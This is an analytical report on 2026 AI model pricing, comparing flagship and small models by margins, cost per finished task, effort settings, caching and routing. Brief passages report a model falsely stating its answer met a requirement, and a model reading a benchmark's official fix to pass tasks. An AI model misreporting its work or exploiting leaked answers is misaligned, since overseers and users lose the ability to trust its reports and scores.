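Serving cost is less likely to explain the whole 80-fold price gap to the flagships. In October, Willison noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Kimi was priced at $2 and $10, a fifth of the price of the other two. If Kimi's price is a fair guide to the cost of providing a model of that ability, cost would account for a factor of about 20 and a higher markup on the flagships for the remaining factor of four. This division is rough, because Moonshot's price contains a margin of unknown size and Fable may need far more computing power than Kimi. Cost does play some part in flagship prices. *deepseek is back*, an article comparing models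 in 2026, mentions that OpenAI hinted it had doubled the price of GPT-5.5 partly because the model was larger.

The main evidence that competition drove OpenAI's July price cut is its timing and the matching prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* linked the cut to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and to customers' growing interest in price. One of those models, MiniMax M2.7, cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. At launch, Luna cost about three times as much for input and five times as much for output. After the cut, its output price matched M2.7's and its input price was a third lower. On the same day, Willison moved a demonstration website from Google's Flash-Lite to Luna, which had just become the cheaper of the two, showing how quickly a small customer with a simple task can change providers.

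The pattern continued in the autumn, when GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 and $0.50 on September 22. Haiku 5.5 launched at the same price on October 7, as did Muse Ember about a month later. Willison observed that Haiku "exactly matches the price of GPT-6 Luna" up to its threshold. Three companies with different models are unlikely to have set the same prices by adding up their own costs. Flagship prices also match. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40, and their predecessors both cost $10 and $50. Companies that match each other's prices don't necessarily drive them down to cost.

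Price discrimination explains the unequal July cuts better than cost does. OpenAI gave the largest reduction to the model whose customers had the most alternatives and none to the one whose customers had the fewest. *better call sol the workhorse*, a review of GPT-5.6, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that enterprises had been complaining about their bills. The cut gave them a cheaper option without lowering what they paid for Sol. But OpenAI soon lowered Sol's price too, to $4 and $20 under a promotion and then to $2 and $10 with GPT-6 Sol. By then it had placed Astra above Sol at $10 and $50.

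A cheap model can also help to sell an expensive one. All three of the older providers recommend using the two together. Anthropic suggests that Fable or Opus should plan a job and hand out the subtasks to Haiku, OpenAI suggested the same division between Sol and Luna, and Google described Hydrogen as an "execution engine" for Carbon and Argon. Suppose a coding job needs a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000, and then Luna reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 to carry it out. With no caching and no surcharge for long prompts, the costs before and after the July cut were:

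| | Sol's plan | Luna's work | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 30 | $0.80 | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| After July 30 | $0.80 | $0.64 | $1.44 |

With the same budget, the customer can now run 2.8 times as many jobs, and so buys 2.8 times as many plans from Sol, whose price OpenAI didn't change. But the customer could instead use Luna for the planning, or buy the plan from Anthropic and the execution from OpenAI. The argument works best inside a company's own products, where the customer pays one subscription and the software picks the models. On the same day, OpenAI also reduced how much of a subscriber's allowance Luna and Terra use, without changing the subscription price.

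Google may care less about API prices because it uses its small model so heavily itself. Hydrogen runs the AI features in Google Search and serves the free tier of the Gemini API. Google therefore has reasons to build the model besides selling API access, and may see little to gain from matching a price of ten cents.

Of the four explanations, competition best explains how low the cheaper models' prices are and when they fell. Price discrimination best explains how much more the flagships cost. Serving cost limits both. The effect on flagship sales is plausible, but the evidence for it is the providers' own advice about how to use their models.

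### What outsiders can tell about margins

None of the four companies publishes its margin on an individual model, meaning the share of the price left after the cost of serving it. Price changes allow rough estimates if the company wasn't selling at a loss.

OpenAI may have kept at least 71 cents of every dollar it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna at the launch price. This estimate assumes that the price after the July cut, 20 cents for every dollar of the launch price, covered the serving cost, and that OpenAI's published efficiency gains had just reduced that cost by 30 percent. The cost before those gains would then have been at most 29 cents. The margin would be lower if fuller batches also cut the cost during July, and the estimate fails if OpenAI now sells Luna below cost to win customers.

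A similar calculation works for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, whose price doubled on December 1 when its introductory offer ended, although the model and the chips didn't change. If the introductory price covered the cost, at least half of the new price is margin. But a company might accept a loss on an introductory offer, so this is weaker evidence than Luna's permanent price cut. The half-price batch rates are also ambiguous, because a provider can run that work when its chips would otherwise be idle.

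A model priced well above its serving cost can still lose money, because the margin also has to cover training, research and free users. Models share some of these expenses, for example when a provider distills a small model from a large one. Dividing the shared expenses between Haiku and Fable is an accounting decision, so accountants could reasonably disagree about whether Haiku makes money.

The wider a provider's margin, the further it can move a price without changing the model. Most price changes in 2026 were cuts, but several promotions end on fixed dates. The introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on January 1, 2027, and on January 12 Google will start charging $1.875 per million tokens to store text in Hydrogen's cache. A company planning its 2027 budget around a Google model should use the later prices.

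## Is the cheaper model cheaper once the work is done?

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per finished task if it writes more tokens, takes more steps, or makes mistakes that somebody has to fix. Extra tokens seldom cancel out an eightyfold price gap, but the cost of fixing mistakes often can.

### Lower prices, higher bills

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model with the lower list price costs more to use. They sent eight models 11,872 questions, grouped into nine tasks such as competition mathematics, science and programming, and added up the charges. They defined each model's list price as its input price plus its output price per million tokens.

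| Model | List price (input + output) | Total bill for all nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |

Eight models form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair on nine tasks gives 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8 percent, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had the third-lowest list price but the third-highest actual cost. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it cost six times as much as GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2's list price was four and a half times higher.

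The main cause was reasoning tokens. Over the whole study, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 208 million of them and Opus 4.6 about 24 million. On one competition problem, about the odds of winning a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved it in much the same way, with visible answers of 562 and 586 tokens. But GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens first, and Gemini wrote 11,749. GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, while Gemini's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

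To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens free of charge. They compared the ranking by list price with the ranking by actual cost using Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With reasoning tokens included, an average of 6.1 of the 28 pairs were in the opposite order on each task, and tau was 0.563. Without them, the average fell to 1.8 pairs and tau rose to 0.873. Reasoning tokens therefore explain most, but not all, of the reversals.

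The May 2026 revision by Chen and colleagues covered 12 tasks, including work by agents, and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in 32 percent of comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80 percent below that of GPT-5.4, but it cost 38 percent more to use. The revision adds a second cause of these reversals, the number of turns. On the same query, one model might take ten times as many turns with its tools as another, and the user pays for it to reread the conversation on each turn.

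A buyer can't easily predict these costs. Chen and colleagues ran 60 competition problems six times each on three models. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case it used 9.7 times as many. A company that tries one example on two models may learn very little about which is cheaper.

### The cheapest models mostly stayed cheap

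A small model with a lower list price can also be cheaper to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-lowest bill, although four of the other models had lower list prices. Its list price was a fifth of Opus 4.6's, and its bill was about a twentieth. GPT-5 Mini and MiniMax-M2.5, which both had low list prices, were the other two cheapest models to use.

Chen and colleagues ran Haiku with reasoning switched off, which gave it a cost advantage. With reasoning on, it would have cost more and presumably given better answers. The study compared costs but not accuracy, so Haiku's low cost doesn't show that it was the best value.

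A cheaper model is also much more likely to end up costing more when the two models' prices are close. A model at an eightieth of the flagship's price has to use more than eighty times as many tokens to cost more. Haiku 5.5's pelican at maximum effort took 67,647 tokens. It would have cost more than a flagship's only if the flagship had used 845 tokens or fewer, which is less than half of what Haiku used at low effort.

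Among the newest models, one with a lower list price can still cost more to run. In October 2026 Willison reproduced a chart of what it cost Artificial Analysis to run its whole index on each model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, cost $7,260, while GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, cost $5,324. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price as Astra and the same score of 53, but cost $13,129.

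Open-weight models may be especially prone to using extra tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. Nous Research develops open models itself, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Dividing the total bill by the number of correct answers is a simple way to account for quality. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) does this for the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 problems at 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 solved about 91 percent, over five attempts at each problem, at 7.7 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents per correct answer.

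By this measure Terra was the best buy. But cost per correct answer treats a wrong answer as though it cost only its tokens. That may be fair for a puzzle, but a wrong figure in an invoice has to be found and corrected. Suppose a call costs c, the model succeeds with probability p, and putting a failure right costs H. The expected cost of a finished task is then

c + (1 − p) × H

A small model might cost $0.01 per task and succeed 80 percent of the time, while a large one might cost $0.80 and succeed 95 percent of the time.

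| Cost of putting a failure right (H) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.21 | $0.85 |
| $5 | $1.01 | $1.05 |
| $20 | $4.01 | $1.80 |

The two models cost the same when H is about $5.27, which is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate (0.79 ÷ 0.15). Below that the small model is cheaper, and above it the large one is. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values people's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, at which $5.27 buys about nine and a half minutes. So although the small model is an eightieth of the price, it costs more overall if a typical mistake takes someone ten minutes to fix.

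The result depends heavily on the difference in success rates. If the small model succeeded 93 percent of the time instead of 80, the threshold would rise to $39.50, or more than an hour of work. On easy tasks, where both models nearly always succeed, the small one is cheaper at almost any cost of failure.

In a September test, the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) ran 17 models on 21 programming tasks, three times each. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs, at a total cost of $75, while GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 46. Even if Luna had been free, Fable's 12 extra successes would have cost $6.25 each. That is about five minutes of work at the $71.20 an hour that an average American software developer earns, and few developers could diagnose and repair a failed change so quickly.

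*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models that reason before answering with models that don't on difficult mathematics questions. The reasoning models were more economical once a mistake cost more than $0.20. Including a cost for waiting, of up to $5 a minute, raised the threshold to roughly $10. The models are now old, but the gap between the thresholds shows how much the better choice depends on whether anyone is waiting.

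### Failures nobody notices

The formula assumes that someone notices each failure. If nobody does, H becomes the cost of the failure's consequences, which can be far higher than the cost of a repair. For example, a clerk who spots a wrongly sorted customer email may fix it in a few minutes, but the company may lose the customer if nobody notices the mistake.

Suppose a failure costs $2 to fix when someone catches it and $50 when no one does, and that a person can check an answer in three minutes, at a cost of $1.68. With the same two models, the expected cost per task is:

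| | Nobody checks | A person checks every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $10.01 | $2.09 |
| Large model | $3.30 | $2.58 |

Without checks, the large model costs a third as much as the small one. If a person checks everything, the small model is cheaper again, because each failure now costs only $2. The checking costs far more than the small model, so a company that doesn't budget for it leaves out most of the cost. A buyer might skip the check on the large model because its answers seem good enough, but in this example that would raise its cost from $2.58 to $3.30.

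Automatic checks are cheaper, but they miss some failures. If a program catches nine failures in ten, most failures cost only $2, but the average is $6.80. That is above the $5.27 threshold, so the large model is cheaper overall.

Asking the model to check its own work is even less reliable. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest tested effort, reported that its answer met a numerical requirement. The test's checking program found that it did not. The model had done more checking and written a longer report than at low effort, where it passed.

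### A large model at low effort

A small model may be redundant if a buyer can turn a large model's effort down until the two cost about the same. The best public comparison is Artificial Analysis' chart of score against cost per task, which Willison described in November 2026. The index behind the chart combines ten evaluations, including office work, coding and long documents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*, and the cost is a weighted average over them. In the table, "extra high" is the setting just below maximum, which providers call xhigh.

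| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low | 19 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | reasoning off | 9.5 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | extra high | 23.5 | $0.10 |
| Muse Ember | extra high | 34 | $0.12 |
| Muse Ember | maximum | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | extra high | 34.5 | $0.25 |

The list price is identical in every row, but the cost per task varies sixfold. Haiku at extra high effort costs nearly twice as much as Ember at maximum effort and scores slightly lower.

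Both Ember settings lie on the efficiency frontier alongside GPT-6.1 Terra at low effort, so the larger model hasn't displaced the cheapest ones.

The result was different a few months earlier, in July. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that Terra, the mid-sized model, was never the best choice in its family. For every Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or scored as high for less. The size a buyer can do without seems to change with each release, and OpenAI alone released two versions of Terra in those four months.

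To study the effort setting, Sun and colleagues ran the same tasks at each setting on eight models. GPQA tests graduate-level science, Terminal-Bench has agents carry out tasks from a command line, and SWE-Bench Pro has them fix real software. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Test | Luna, low effort | Luna, extra high | Sol, low effort | Sol, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
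| AIME 2026 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 47.7 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model, did about as well at low effort as the smaller Luna did at extra high effort on all four tests. The samples are small, with 44 tasks in the last row, so differences of a few points there mean little. A buyer can evidently get that level of quality from either model by adjusting its effort setting.

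The small model was better value for money on longer coding jobs. Sun and colleagues analyzed published runs of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, and calculated what would happen if a model got a second try whenever it failed.

| Model | Effort on first and second try | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | extra high, extra high | 70.6% | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
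| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high, extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Luna at high effort beat Sol at low effort by 11 points at a quarter of the cost. When Sol used high effort for the second try, it scored 6.2 points higher than Luna but cost $3.37 more. By the expected-cost formula, that is worth paying only if a failure costs more than about $54 to fix. That is 46 minutes of an average software developer's time, and fixing a failed long task could easily take longer.

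High effort can also make a small model look better than it is. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the files given to the agent included the software project's history and sometimes the official fix. Sol read the fix in 16 percent of tasks at low effort and in 75 percent at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and limited internet access, Luna's score at extra high effort fell from 84.1 to 56.8 percent, and Luna went from 7 points ahead of Sol to 2 points behind.

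More effort doesn't always help either. On Terminal-Bench, raising Sol from high to extra high effort let it solve five new tasks, but it failed eight it had solved before. Some of that is luck, since each task ran only once per setting.

The user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, it cost $1.24 per task at extra high effort, or $4.62 with the user's wait counted at the average wage. The higher figure is based on the user doing nothing else while waiting, which is often untrue. When it is true, a model that finishes sooner can justify a much higher price, and a small model that reasons for a long time can lose its cost advantage.

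### Effort doesn't change the price of reading

A 100,000-token prompt costs $0.80 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.01 on GPT-6 Luna, whatever the reasoning effort. A 500-token summary of a document that long would cost $0.82 on Astra with no reasoning, including $0.02 for the output. The same summary would cost about $0.015 on Luna, even with 10,000 reasoning tokens.

On a short question with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, Astra costs 2.8 cents. Luna would have to write about 56,000 tokens to cost as much, which is possible at the highest settings. Low effort makes a flagship competitive mainly on short, difficult questions, and much less so when most of the work is reading.

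Agents read far more than they write. On the DeepSWE tasks, input made up 69 to 91 percent of the cost for every model and setting, and reasoning at most 15 percent. On the Artificial Analysis index, which includes some shorter tasks, input made up 53 percent of the $2,407 it cost to run Gemini 4 Argon.

Lower effort indirectly cuts an agent's input costs, since the agent usually takes fewer steps. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort setting, it averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, and its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

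Turning reasoning off can make an agent more expensive to run. On the easy agent tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Without planning, it took more steps, and each step added the cost of processing the conversation again. The cheapest setting for an agent may therefore be the second-lowest one.

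Prompt caching changes these costs a lot. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in its cache, according to its *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Reading that text back costs a twentieth of the input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and a tenth on Luna.

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, each with the same 100,000 tokens of background, and writes 500 tokens per call at low effort or 5,000 at high effort. Without caching, the input tokens alone would cost $40 on Astra and $0.50 on Luna. With caching, the costs are as follows.

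| | Reading | Writing at low effort | Writing at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.96 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $0.01 | $0.13 |

Caching cuts Astra's reading costs by more than 90 percent, so the effort setting matters much more than it would without a cache. Astra at low effort costs $3.96 in total and Luna at high effort costs about $0.19, a ratio of 21 instead of 80. If Luna can do the job, it is still much cheaper than Astra, even with Astra at low effort.

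The saving depends on the text staying in the cache. OpenAI keeps cached text for at least 30 minutes, so an agent that waits an hour for a person's approval may have to store the text again, which costs $1.00 each time on Astra. OpenAI also offers a feature that compresses long conversations so that the agent has less to read at each step. Caching and compression both save more dollars on an expensive model than on a cheap one.

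### Did Luna really beat Fable?

OpenAI said on July 30, 2026, that its cheap model GPT-5.6 Luna had outperformed Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, on Agents' Last Exam, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99 percent lower. The benchmark consists of long professional jobs with verifiable outcomes. It covers 55 fields, and more than 300 industry experts contributed to it, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

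The scores come from OpenAI's launch page three weeks earlier, where Luna had 50.3 and Fable 5 had 40.5. At that time OpenAI put Luna's cost at about a sixteenth of Fable's. The 80 percent price cut lowered that to about an eightieth, or 98.75 percent less than Fable's cost, so the arithmetic is correct. But the costs are estimates that OpenAI simulated from how its models behave in production, and it warned in a footnote that real results could vary substantially.

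An outside measurement supports the claim about cost. In July, before the price cut, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a task from its index cost $2.75 with Fable 5 and $0.21 with Luna at maximum effort. The 80 percent cut would lower Luna's cost to about $0.04, 98.5 percent below Fable's. But Fable scored 60 on that index and Luna scored 51.

Other results on OpenAI's own launch page also favor Fable. Fable scored 80 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and Luna scored 62.7. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, Fable led by 168 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 72 percent of the time. OpenAI chose the comparison that suited Luna best, Agents' Last Exam. That seems to have been an unusually bad test for Fable, since Anthropic's older and cheaper Opus 4.8 also beat Fable there, with 45.2, but trailed it on the other three tests.

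A model can score about 50 while passing far fewer than half of the jobs. Snorkel AI publishes both a pass rate and a score for each model, and the score is always higher, apparently because it includes partial credit. On a later version of the benchmark, Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort with a score of 48.4 percent and a pass rate of 30.3 percent. OpenAI's own figure for Sol was 52.7, so it was probably reporting scores, and Luna probably passed well under half of the jobs. The expected-cost formula should use the pass rate, because someone still has to finish a half-done job.

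Snorkel AI's list includes Luna only with reasoning off, where it passed 5.7 percent. OpenAI's result presumably came from a much higher setting, so the two don't conflict, but a buyer who uses Luna at its cheapest setting can't expect anything like the advertised performance.

Newer results on the same benchmark support cheaper models more strongly, though not the cheapest ones. GPT-6.1 Terra, with a list price a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's, passed 41.8 percent of jobs, while Astra passed 42.6 percent. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2 percent for an estimated $318, and Astra passed 34.2 percent for $1,100. Sol's list price was a fifth of Astra's, but its bill was between a quarter and a third of Astra's because it read 930 million tokens, while Astra read 581 million.

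## How much of a system's work can be sent to a small model?

An AI agent may call a language model dozens of times during one job, and many of those calls are simple, such as choosing a label or filling in a form. If a small model can handle the simple calls, the buyer pays for a large model only on the rest. The savings depend on what share of the bill the simple calls make up and whether the software can identify them.

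### Nvidia's case for small models

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most agents use only a small part of a large model's ability. Long instructions and a fixed set of tools restrict the model to a few repeated tasks, so they think a small model fine-tuned for those tasks would be enough. They put the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at 10 to 30 times less than that of a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They would still use large models for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

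Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could take over 60 percent of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates the staff of a software company, 40 percent in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They listed what each agent uses a model for and judged which kinds of request a specialized small model could handle. They do not report testing the agents with the models swapped, so the estimates are informed guesses, although the blog post *NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models* presents them as study findings. Belcak called the paper a position piece in a talk published as Arize's *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*.

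The paper discusses three objections:

- A large model may always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps anyway.
- A specialized small model may cost more per token than a shared large one, because its owner can't keep the chips busy and has to pay people to run them. Belcak and colleagues call this a valid view and the question unsettled.
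- The industry has a head start in building agents around large models. They accept that this could decide the outcome.

The cost objection has weakened since 2025, because developers can get cheap lower-tier models from providers with plenty of traffic. This strengthens the case for using small models in agents, but not for each company running its own.

In a Hacker News discussion started in July 2025, the commenter sReinwald wrote that the paper hardly mentions the length of agents' prompts. Claude Sonnet 4's instructions alone reportedly took up about 25,000 tokens, and small models become less reliable as their prompts fill up. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents small models trained for agent work, acknowledges that long and open-ended tasks remain hard for them.

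The same commenter argued that a small model might need three or four attempts where a large one usually succeeds on the first, and that splitting a job into subtasks multiplies both the text the model has to read and the errors. With retries alone, the small model would still be cheaper, since four attempts at a tenth of the price cost 40 percent as much as one attempt by the large model. But if the developer also split the job into five calls, each with the full instructions and four attempts, the small model would cost twice as much as the large one.

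Alexei Novikov, in a letter on Nvidia's page of responses to the paper, pointed out that some people expect large reasoning models to replace these divided workflows, which would leave fewer narrow calls to send to small models.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells chips for data centers and for personal computers, so it can profit from both halves of a mixed system. Two of the seven model families the paper cites as evidence of small models' ability are Nvidia's.

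### Five kinds of call in a home-automation system

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, October 2026) measured what Belcak and colleagues had estimated. The researchers studied Wactorz, an open-source system that controls smart-home devices through Home Assistant and calls a language model for five purposes. They wrote 280 test cases based on a real household and a real office.

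| Call | What the model has to produce | Test cases | Average prompt (tokens) | Share of the bill with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | One of four labels, such as "control a device now" | 36 | 499 | 0.5% |
| Home Assistant action | One of ten labels, such as "list the devices" | 28 | 721 | 0.5% |
| Device control | The exact commands for the right devices | 116 | 28,122 | 81.3% |
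| Planning | A specification for an automation, such as an alert when a door opens | 50 | 9,703 | 14.3% |
| Code generation | Python code that carries out part of the plan | 50 | 814 | 3.5% |

Device control makes up 81 percent of the bill because each prompt includes a list of everything in the building that Wactorz can control.

Kasnesis and colleagues tested seven local models, from 0.8 to 26 billion parameters, and two hosted ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The local models ran at 4 bits per parameter on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia academic grant supplied the machine. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right.

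| Model | All cases | Intent | Action | Device control | Planning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.2 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.2 | 61.1 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 58.2 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 57.1 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 78.6 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma4 12B | 88.2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
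| Gemma4 26B | 90.7 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.6 | 80.6 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, did clearly worse than the hosted models only at writing code. Sonnet succeeded where Gemma failed in ten of the 50 coding cases, and the reverse never happened. On device control, Sonnet succeeded where Gemma failed in five cases, again with no reverse cases. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance but may well be real.

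The overall scores hide a safety problem. In 39 of the device-control cases, the user asked for something the building didn't have, so the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B issued a command anyway in 87 percent of them. Qwen3.5 0.8B never did, but only because it returned an empty list for every request, which accounted for its entire score of 33.6 percent. Across the models, 76 percent of the unwanted commands were for a device that was in the building, so software that only checks whether a device exists would have let them through.

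The good results for device control also came from fairly large local models. If models under 10 billion parameters handled the first three kinds of call and Sonnet handled planning and code, the combined score would be about 88 percent, slightly below the score for Haiku 4.5 used for everything.

Local models were faster on short prompts and slower on long ones. The table gives average seconds per call.

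| Model | Intent | Action | Device control | Planning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma4 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

Turning on a light takes two calls, one to identify the user's intent and then one to control the device. Together they take about 3.4 seconds with Haiku, 5.3 with Sonnet and 10.5 with Gemma4 26B.

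Kasnesis and colleagues then calculated what different combinations of models would have scored and cost on the same 280 cases.

| Arrangement | Correct | Hosted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 for everything | 89.6% | $3.06 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 92.5% | $0.56 |
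| The best local model for each kind of call | 91.8% | $0 |
| Gemma4 26B for everything | 90.7% | $0 |

Sending only code generation to Sonnet would have done better still, with about 94.6 percent correct for $0.42. The results for these combinations look slightly better than they should, because the researchers picked the best local models using the same cases.

The savings also depend on hosted prices that buyers could already beat. Haiku 4.5's device-control bill matches its full input price, so those calls got no caching discount, even though the device list is the same each time. A cache can reuse only text that matches from the start of the prompt, and Wactorz puts the user's request before the list. Putting the list first could remove most of that cost. Switching to Haiku 5.5, released the same month, would cut the cost of running all 280 cases on Haiku from $3.06 to about 38 cents,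 allowing for its higher token counts.

The researchers also tested three arrangements on a working installation, where one person judged 46 requests by whether the right thing happened in the building. Sonnet alone handled 40 correctly for $2.47. Sonnet for planning and code, with local models for the rest, handled 39 for $0.70, or 28 percent of the cost. Local models alone handled 36. Sonnet alone made some odd mistakes, including switching on every light in the house when asked to link the living-room lights to a door sensor that didn't exist. The one-case difference between the first two arrangements means little, since there were only 46 cases and the judge knew which arrangement was running, but the large saving is convincing.

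### Trying the small model first

Wactorz can assign a model to each kind of call in advance because its software knows which call it is making. A general chatbot receives easy and hard questions through the same box, so its developer needs another way to separate them. One way is a cascade, which works in three steps:

1. The small model answers every query.
2. A check estimates whether the answer is good enough. It might run generated code against tests, or look at how much probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
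3. The system returns answers that pass and sends the other queries to the large model.

If the small model costs c per query, the large one costs C, and the cascade escalates a share e of queries, the average cost is c + e × C. That is cheaper than always using the large model as long as

e < 1 − c ÷ C

When the large model costs three times as much as the small one, the cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 67 percent of queries. When it costs eighty times as much, the limit is 98.75 percent. The table shows the savings compared with always using the large model.

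| Share escalated | Large model costs 3 times as much | Large model costs 80 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 89% |
| 30% | 37% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 49% |
| 70% | 3% loss | 29% |

Here c and C are costs per query, which can differ a lot from list prices per token because hard queries tend to be longer. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give an example in which 2 percent of queries go to a model that costs 25 times as much per token. Routing cuts the bill almost 17-fold if all queries are the same length, but by less than a third if the hard ones use 100 times as many tokens.

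The formula also leaves out wrong answers that pass the check. If cost were all that mattered, the best check would accept every answer, because no query would go to the large model. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a check on invoice data that confirms that the date is a date and the total is a number. An answer with the wrong account number would pass. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per query, the large one 80 cents, and an unnoticed mistake $50. If the cascade lets through one more mistake per hundred queries than the large model would have made, it adds 50 cents to the average cost per query, more than half of the 79 cents it could save at most.

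An escalated query also takes longer, because the user waits for the small model, the check and the large model in turn. Someone has to maintain the check too, because a threshold that worked last month may be wrong after a price cut, a new model or a change in what customers ask. For example, OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price in July would have immediately justified trying Luna on harder queries.

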